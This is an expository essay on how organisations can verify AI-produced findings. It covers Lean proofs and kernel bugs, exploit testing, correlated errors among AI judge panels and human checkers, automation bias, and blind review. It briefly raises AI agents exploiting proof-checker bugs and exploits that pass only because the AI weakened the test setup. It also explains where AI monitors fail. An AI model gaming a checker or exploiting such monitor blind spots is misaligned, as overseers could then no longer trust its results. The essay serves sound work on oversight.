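A correct formal theorem doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the proof in its paper. Lean checks only the formal proof, so anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

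The same caution applies to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three that had none, because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that nobody has systematically tested what the code establishes for many AI-written proofs, including these.

### Bugs in the proof checker

The kernel is a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an independently written checker called nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Another checker had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had adapted that part of Lean's code.

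The computer scientist Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that separate checkers are worth the trouble, and knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The Collatz proof gives this view less support than it first seems to, because the copy of nanoda that accepted it was a week old. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, and the current version would have rejected the proof. The adapted checker is a clearer example of a second program adding nothing, because it inherited the first one's mistake.

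Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One has a computer-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, given standard assumptions about set theory. Bugs in Lean's compiler could still affect that kernel, so its developers also produced a version in another programming language, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Mathematicians used the verified kernel to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026, according to the kernel's developer, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

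Mistaken theorem statements have been much more common than kernel bugs that let a false proof through. An organization that has already checked a proof with several kernels would therefore usually gain more from having another person read the theorem and its definitions than from running another kernel.

### Two proofs from 2026

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. In 2019 two mathematicians announced a 19-page proof, which turned out to be wrong. Aaronson had not yet studied it carefully when he wrote, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, that it looked "very approachable and clear".

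In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that its AI system had found on the third day of a run. Lean verified the proof. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read it and sent comments. They also wrote a shorter account for experts. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate and the experts' reading.

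These two checks protect against different mistakes. Lean would catch the kind of wrong step that can go unnoticed in a human proof. The experts know what the conjecture should say and could notice if the AI system had proved something else.

The other case tested arguments that mathematicians had relied on for decades. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version of the proof, which dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff had written in 24 days.

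*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that most of the errors Axiom found in the published work were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but that 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on a claim to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way.

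For forty years, mathematicians relied on a correct theorem with a faulty proof. Anyone who approved the proof confirmed it wrongly, although a checker who asked only whether the theorem was true would have been right to approve it.

To trust the result, people need to read the final theorem and the definitions behind it, but not all 43.1 million lines of Axiom's code. If the definition of one of the listed families accidentally included every finite simple group, the classification would be trivially true and Lean would still accept it.

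### Working exploits

In software security, a working exploit can prove that a flaw exists. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent, such as reading a protected file. One success is enough, but a failed attempt proves much less, since a different input might work. An organization that accepts only findings with working exploits will therefore confirm few false findings but may reject many real flaws. Lean, by contrast, can prove claims about every possible input, such as that a program never reads past the end of its memory, provided that the formal description matches the program people run.

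An exploit can also work in a test but not against a real deployment. This can happen if the AI system tested an old version, switched off a standard protection or used a password that a real attacker wouldn't have. These conditions are like the assumptions in a formal theorem, and a person has to review them.

Rerunning the exploit in the environment that came with the report would repeat any such mistake. A checker can instead install the official release, with its normal settings, on a clean machine, put a long random number in a file that the software should protect, and see whether the exploit retrieves the number. The AI system can't guess the number, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the exploit read the file.

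## Errors that human checkers share with the model

Decades ago, software engineers studied how people working separately come to make the same mistakes. Some hoped to make critical programs safer by having programmers separately write several versions and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. Voting helps only if the versions tend to fail on different inputs.

### Programs that failed together

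In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

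The 27 programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Students at different universities still wrote programs that failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from California failed all of them too. The Californian program failed fewer than one test in a thousand overall, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

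Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. For example, the programs had to detect whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot one of the two cases.

About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove mistakes unique to one programmer more easily than it removes common misconceptions. Similarly, after an automatic filter and a first checker have removed the obviously false AI findings, a larger share of the remaining false ones could be the kind that misleads most people.

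The experiment used short programs, mostly by students with less than a year of professional experience, who were free to consult the same reference books. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson had cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that cause programs to fail together.

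### Why some cases mislead everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written programs will fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. If two programmers are chosen at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

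chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the failures were independent, only the first term would remain. They are independent only if every input is equally hard, because otherwise the variance is greater than zero.

The same formula applies to people who check AI findings. Suppose that 180 of 200 false findings are easy to recognize as false, and 5% of checkers approve each one. The other 20 are hard, and 55% of checkers approve each one. An average checker approves 9 of the easy findings and 11 of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Two checkers both approve an average of 180 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.55² = 6.5 false findings, whereas they would both approve two if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, although neither has influenced the other. The earlier common-cause example is an extreme version of this, in which every checker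 approves the hard findings.

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws all the programmers from one population, so the same inputs are hard for each of them. A different kind of check can have different hard cases. Suppose the second checker runs the software instead of reading the report, and that the original 20 hard findings are easy for this method while 20 others are hard. On average, each checker still approves 20 false findings, but only 1.5 are approved by both, which is fewer than if their errors were independent.

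Training can make checkers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. An organization that trains all its checkers on the same list of past mistakes may face the same trade-off, because each person improves but they all still miss whatever isn't on the list.

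### Panels of AI judges

AI reviewers cost much less than people, but several models used in place of extra human checkers can provide far fewer independent checks than there are models. Kohli's panel of nine models from seven model families was worth only 2.18 independent votes by the formula for the effective number of checks. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

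All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51, so unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time (290 of 319), compared with more than 99.9% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges.

Some of the 51 errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel supplied only 1.99 effective votes on another test, which had fixed right answers and asked the models to choose the better of two responses.

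Using models from different companies did not prevent shared errors. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%.

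A larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models the same kind of sentence task and two similar ones. By Kohli's measure, the panel had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Other measures, which compare the models' answers with the full range of human answers, gave 2.3 to 6.5.

Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with less accurate models that made different mistakes. The best replacements made the panels' errors more diverse and raised the accuracy of their majority verdicts by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

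For comparison, Kohli estimates that simulated panels of ten people supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. For each item, Kohli drew ten answers at random from the 100 that people had given. The figures therefore describe strangers and don't account for the training and conversations that can lead colleagues to make the same errors. The model panel had only nine members, and for nine people the formula gives 3.9 to 5.5 effective votes.

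Carelessness can also raise the effective number of independent opinions, because people who occasionally click the wrong answer do so on different items. The human figures suggest that people's errors overlap less than models' errors do, but they don't show that nine experts on one team would provide four or five independent opinions.

Overlap is a particular problem when AI reviewers check an AI finding, because the finding itself came from a model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are their false-confirmation rates and r is the correlation between their errors:

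chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If each judge accepts 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. Replacing one judge with a model less similar to the other might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the joint acceptance rate to 3.3%. But if the replacement accepts 15% of false claims, the joint rate is 4.3%, slightly above the original 4.2%.

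The researchers found a similar pattern when they read models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Several AI reviewers can still be a useful filter before people look at a finding. But the panel results suggest that after the first few models, another adds very little, while a person who makes different mistakes could add much more.

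### How far people's errors differ from models' errors

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, compared people and AI models on photographs like those used in everyday legal disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. The set had 200 authentic photographs and 1,200 AI-generated versions of them. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images, and four AI models judged all 1,400.

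The people were right 64.8% of the time and called authentic photographs fake about as often as they accepted fakes as real. The models never called an authentic photograph fake, but they accepted more than half of the fakes. All four models accepted the same fake in 38.8% of cases, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

The correlation in which images were judged correctly was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. One fake image showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently called it real because the lighting and textures looked natural, but one participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way.

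The human figure may be too low for people in general. The correlations cover 999 images that at least one person had judged, with about six usable human judgments per authentic photograph but fewer than two per fake. Individual slips therefore made the human results noisier and probably weakened their correlation with the models' results. Tan and colleagues tested members of the public rather than forensic examiners, who might make different mistakes.

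Even when the correlation is weak, people and models share many errors. Both were wrong on 15.2% of the images. On another 18.8%, most models were wrong but people were right, and on 10.4%, most people were wrong but models were right. These figures imply that people were wrong on 25.6% of the images and models on 34.0%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 8.7% of the images. The actual rate was about 1.7 times as high.

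Medical studies also find that people and models make partly different errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, which compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that the models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from one another's. It also cites Jiang and colleagues (2024), who found that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. A radiologist may therefore be least helpful on the scans where the AI most needs correcting.

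### Information that is missing

Models seem especially likely to miss what a document leaves out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing some passages and deleting others. The best AI system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reader should ask whether the researchers tested many outcomes and published only the favourable ones. If the eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss even one of the 100 errors would have been under 2%.

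Combining the systems helped much more here than in Kohli's panel because an error counted as caught if any one system found it. But this rule also collects every false alarm. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in AI judges that compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Each judge scored a correct note and a flawed copy. The eight judge designs scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something had been left out, where guessing would give 50%.

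People may not share this weakness. Litvak tested no human reviewers, but Fox and colleagues cite another planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions in clinical notes about as often as objective errors. If that result holds elsewhere, an organization could ask its human checkers to focus on what an AI report omits, such as a product's documented limitations or a test that nobody ran.

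Changing the task can also help the models. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. It still missed most of the omissions, but judges that only looked for problems could not reliably tell notes with omissions from complete ones.

### How people come to share a model's mistakes

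Some cases are hard for both people and models because the evidence is poor. A blurred scan, for example, can hide a tumour from both. Having more people or models read the scan helps little, and a better scan or a biopsy would help more.

People and models also learn from the same sources. Amoei and colleagues note that a model trained largely on medical text written by people may learn the rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. If textbooks describe a disease mainly as it appears in men, both a doctor and a model may fail to recognize it in women.

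A human checker and the model may also use the same document. If a software manual wrongly states that a function checks the length of its input, a reviewer and a model that both rely on the manual will overlook the same flaw. Someone who tests the function with a very long input could discover it.

Training can make a model's remaining mistakes harder for people to notice. Companies train many models partly on people's ratings of their answers, but raters can penalize only the mistakes they see. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers, 80 of them obvious and 20 persuasive. If people notice 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the persuasive ones, a checker catches 76 of the 100. If training then removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often people notice it, 8 obvious and 16 persuasive ones remain, and the checker catches about 10 of these 24.

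In this example, the model has improved and fewer false answers get past the checker, about 14 instead of 24. But the checker's catch rate has fallen from 76% to 43%. An organization that measured its checkers on an older model could therefore overestimate how well they will catch a newer model's mistakes.

Human checkers may also use AI. A reviewer who asks a chatbot whether a reported flaw is real and passes on its answer is giving another model's opinion, even though it is counted as a human check. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of 200 false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.30, near the level Tan and colleagues found between people and models, both will accept the same seven or so claims. At 0.75, a typical level between two models in that study, both will accept about 16. An organization that counts human checks should ask which tools each person used.

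### The Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, after terrorists attacked commuter trains in Madrid, Spanish police found a partial fingerprint on a plastic bag that had held detonators. According to the FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case*, they sent digital images of the print to the FBI, whose automated search of a database of millions of prints returned a short list of possible matches. CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006) reports that the list had 20 candidates and that Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, ranked fourth. An FBI examiner declared that the print was Mayfield's, and two more confirmed the identification.

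The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how the FBI's mistaken match of a fingerprint to Mayfield stood for two months. The FBI identified Mayfield on March 19 and put him under 24-hour surveillance. On April 13 the Spanish police sent a negative report on the match, but the FBI laboratory did not re-examine the print. The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19 the Spanish police announced that the print came from an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologized.

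The Inspector General's review lists the unusual similarity of the two men's prints as a main cause of the error. It also describes circular reasoning, in which the examiners let Mayfield's print influence how they read unclear details in the print from Madrid. They relied on extremely small features and accepted inadequate explanations for the differences between the prints.

The review concluded that too much faith in the search technology did not contribute to the examiners' error. But the search probably contributed in another way, by finding a print that was unusually likely to mislead them. Suppose one unrelated print in ten million looks enough like the print from a crime scene to fool a careful examiner. A suspect the police found through a witness would almost never have such a print. But a database of 50 million prints would contain about five, and a program that ranks prints by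 similarity would put them near the top of its list.

A checker who rarely makes mistakes on ordinary cases may make many more on the false findings that an AI system selects from millions of lines of code or thousands of scans. The features that led the system to select a false finding can also convince a person that it is real.

A fourth FBI examiner with the same training and images might well have agreed with the other three. The Spanish examiners, who worked separately and so provided a more independent check, did not accept the match. The FBI had this valid rejection more than three weeks before the arrest but kept relying on its own three confirmations.

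### Measuring shared errors with a paired-error audit

An organization can measure how often its checkers and its model make the same mistakes. Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit for hospitals considering an AI system for diagnosis. Clinicians record their diagnoses before they see the model's output, and the hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information. Evaluators then compare both answers with a reference standard chosen in advance.

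Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with invented results for 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of them, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5% of cases (the double-fault rate), which is 2.1 times as many.

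The correlation between the errors is only about 0.10, so a correlation that looks negligible can double the number of shared errors. A checker's overall error rate can also be misleading. In the table, the clinicians are wrong in 8.6% of the cases that the model gets right (80 of 925) but in 20% of those it gets wrong (15 of 75). A hospital that used the clinicians' overall error rate of 9.5% to predict how many of the model's mistakes they would miss would underestimate the number by about half.

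The clinicians in this example still help, since they correctly diagnose 60 of the 75 cases that the model gets wrong. Some of the 15 shared errors may also be detected, because if the clinician and the model give different wrong diagnoses, their disagreement shows that at least one of them is mistaken. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician.

Because shared errors are rare, an audit needs many cases. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the double-fault rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the rate is more than, say, 1.2 times what independence predicts, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that limit. With 1,000 cases, independence predicts about seven shared errors and the limit is between eight and nine, a difference that chance can easily hide. Even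 if the errors were independent, the model would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

Each false reference case, described earlier, is more informative if it comes from the model's own known mistakes. If checkers approve 40 of 200 such cases, the 95% confidence interval for their false-confirmation rate is about 15% to 26%, which rules out the 9.5% that their overall error rate would suggest.

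Both methods need cases with known answers, and a set of known mistakes can leave out the most important ones. An organization usually learns that a finding was false because a checker rejected it or because something later went wrong. False findings that every checker approved and that caused no visible trouble remain in its records as true. To find some of them, the organization would have to retest a random sample of approved findings with stronger evidence.

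## How seeing the AI's answer weakens a second opinion

Two people who would make different mistakes working alone may make the same one if the second knows what the first concluded. A blind check, made without knowing what the model or earlier checkers concluded, prevents this. Some hospitals require nurses to check each other's work in a similar way before giving a patient a drug, but nurses rarely manage it.

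### Double-checking drugs in hospitals

In 2016 researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients. For most drugs, the hospital required a second nurse to check the order, the dose calculation and the prepared drug without hearing any details from the first. Observers recorded how each check went. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

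The rule applied to 3,563 doses:

| What the second nurse did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after hearing details from the first nurse (a "primed" check) | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Checked incompletely or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, they found no significant link between double-checking and errors. A modest benefit is still possible, since the margin of error includes up to a 35% reduction in the odds of an error. Readers can also learn almost nothing about independent checks from this result, because there were only 36 of them and the researchers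 grouped them with the primed ones.

Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Across the whole hospital, the checks cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

For the other 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of them, and these had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. Nearly all of these checks were again primed. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, so a primed check may help when someone requests it because they are unsure. But because nurses chose which doses to check, the checked doses may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

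*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only three were of good quality. One linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy.

The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) objected to the review's conclusion in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. Six of the 13 studies measured only whether nurses followed the policy, and most did not separate independent checks from primed ones. The studies therefore can't show that independent checks fail when nurses carry them out. ISMP recommends reserving these checks for a few high-risk drugs and tasks, because staff who lack time do them superficially.

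A simulation with planted errors gives some support to both sides. Among pairs of nurses told to double-check, 7 of 21 found the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs told to use a single check. Most of the double-checking pairs still missed them, and in some pairs the second nurse talked the first out of a justified concern. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had occurred before the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together without noticing the error.

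A confirmation is weaker evidence when the checker defers to a colleague. In the earlier example, where each checker confirms 95% of true findings and 10% of false ones, Bayes' rule implies that an independent confirmation multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 9.5. Suppose a second checker, knowing that the first approved, accepts half of the findings on trust and judges the rest properly. The second checker then confirms 97.5% of true findings and 55% of false ones, so their confirmation multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

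A rejection from the same person still divides the odds by 18, as an independent rejection does, because nobody rejects a finding on trust. An organization whose checkers see each other's verdicts should therefore give full weight to their objections but much less weight to their agreement than to independent agreement.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own evidence or judgment. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training prevents it. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw unaltered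 recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The group with the flawed advice also got the first-choice diagnosis right less often, by 18 points after adjustment. These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups saw unaltered advice. If so, and if the groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the three altered cases was about twice as large.

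Every physician in the trial had access to a model, so the difference combines two effects. Wrong advice can mislead someone who would otherwise have been right, but it also deprives them of the help that correct advice would have given. An earlier trial with an older AI system, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, included a group that worked without AI:

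| | Physicians with the AI's list | Physicians without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the list included the correct diagnosis | 84.1% correct | 72.7% correct |
| Cases where the list left it out | 30.7% correct | 38.6% correct |

In the first column, physicians scored more than 50 points lower when the AI's list was wrong. Most of that gap came from harder cases, since physicians who never saw a list also did much worse on the cases that the AI got wrong. The remaining 8 points could easily be due to chance.

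A study by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so harder cases are a less likely explanation for the drop in accuracy. But the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and had no record of the system's mistakes, so a familiar tool might mislead them less.

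People can also trust a model too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, in which an AI model outperformed 78% of the radiologists on one measure of accuracy. Showing them its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it less weight than it deserved. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessment wholesale, but they may still have accepted particular mistakes. An organization needs to test its checkers to find out whether they defer to a model.

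### When the model answers second

A model's answer can also shift toward a person's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 US physicians to work with a customized version of GPT-4 on up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the model, and could then revise those answers.

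The researchers later compared the answers in 58 of the cases, 29 from each group. When the model answered second, after seeing the physician's three diagnoses, 14 of its 29 outputs (48%) included all three. When it answered first, only one of its 29 outputs (3%) included all three diagnoses that a physician had independently given for the same case.

The 2025 preprint *From Tool to Teammate* quotes an instruction for the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the instruction evidently didn't work. The researchers had not planned the comparison that produced the 14 to 1 gap, and the sample was small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. A more reliable method would be to send the model only the case and have separate software compare the two sets of answers afterwards.

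The order had less effect on the physicians' own accuracy. They scored 75% without AI, 82% when the model answered second and 85% when it answered first. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model scored about 90% by itself, so following it usually helped. A physician who adopts a good model's answers can become more accurate but less useful as a check on that model.

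### Less effort when others also check

Knowing that someone else is checking can make a person put in less effort, even if they never see the other person's answer. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear facilities could make them less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces the main steps of his argument. An added guard can cause a failure that defeats all the others, for instance by helping the attackers. Guards may also do less because they expect their colleagues to make up for it, which Sagan calls "social shirking". People who feel better protected may also take more risks. Similarly, a first checker might approve a doubtful AI finding because a second person will look at it.

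In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption, and tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

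| Guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard is worthwhile in all three versions, but whether to add a fourth depends on the version. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is, and proposed measuring it in the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already stage.

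Two laboratory experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured shirking directly. Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. Participants who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. The pair's combined results were no better than one person's.

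Partners each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did not beat individuals. Either people working alone caught more than 89% of failures, or partners missed many of the same ones, because pairs would otherwise have found more failures than individuals. When participants expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did find more failures than individuals.

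The effect can also occur when the other checker is a machine. Gizmodo reported on an experiment in which people inspected circuit boards for defects. Those who believed that a competent robot had already inspected the boards found an average of 3.2 defects, 20% fewer than the comparison group, according to Pinker in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* People may therefore check an AI finding less carefully if it comes with a note that three other models have verified it.

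After a real failure, it is hard to tell whether reviewers shirked. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the crash. But the reviewers would also have missed the mistake if they had all worked hard from the same incorrect drawing.

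### Blind comparison of fingerprints

In 2011 Ulery and colleagues published a large study of 169 fingerprint examiners who didn't know each other's conclusions. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints from a set of 744. The examiners made six false identifications, or 0.1% of their comparisons of prints from different people. They made the opposite mistake much more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same person.

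On average, about 23 examiners judged each pair of fingerprints, and no two made the same false identification. A blind second examination would therefore have exposed all six false identifications and most of the false exclusions. By contrast, the FBI examiners who confirmed the mistaken match in the Mayfield case knew that a colleague had already declared it a match.

This is encouraging evidence for blind checks, but six errors are too few to rule out rare pairs that several examiners would misjudge. The study also had no group of examiners who knew a colleague's conclusion, so it can't show how many errors blinding prevented.

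### Keeping a second opinion independent

The simplest protection is to have checkers record a judgment before they see the model's. Amoei and colleagues recommend this whenever a hospital uses a model for diagnosis. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case than those who saw the model's analysis first. Their final answers were no more accurate, but the researchers could see what each physician had concluded alone. A hospital needs that information for a paired-error audit.

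A reviewer can easily record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer when the question can be asked without the model, such as whether a scan shows cancer. This is harder when the model has searched a million lines of code and reported a flaw in one of them, because a reviewer who doesn't know where to look would have to repeat the search. A compromise is to give the reviewer the relevant file, mixed with similar files that the model classified as safe, and ask whether any of them contains a flaw.

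Suppose a reviewer working this way finds a real flaw 40% of the time and, when the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, independently reports the same one 1% of the time. (Both rates are invented.) If the reviewer reports the same flaw as the model, the odds that it is real rise 40-fold. If not, the odds fall by only about 40%, so the reviewer should read the AI's report and check the claim directly. This two-stage check takes more of the reviewer's time, so an organization would probably want to reserve it for findings where a false confirmation would be especially harmful.

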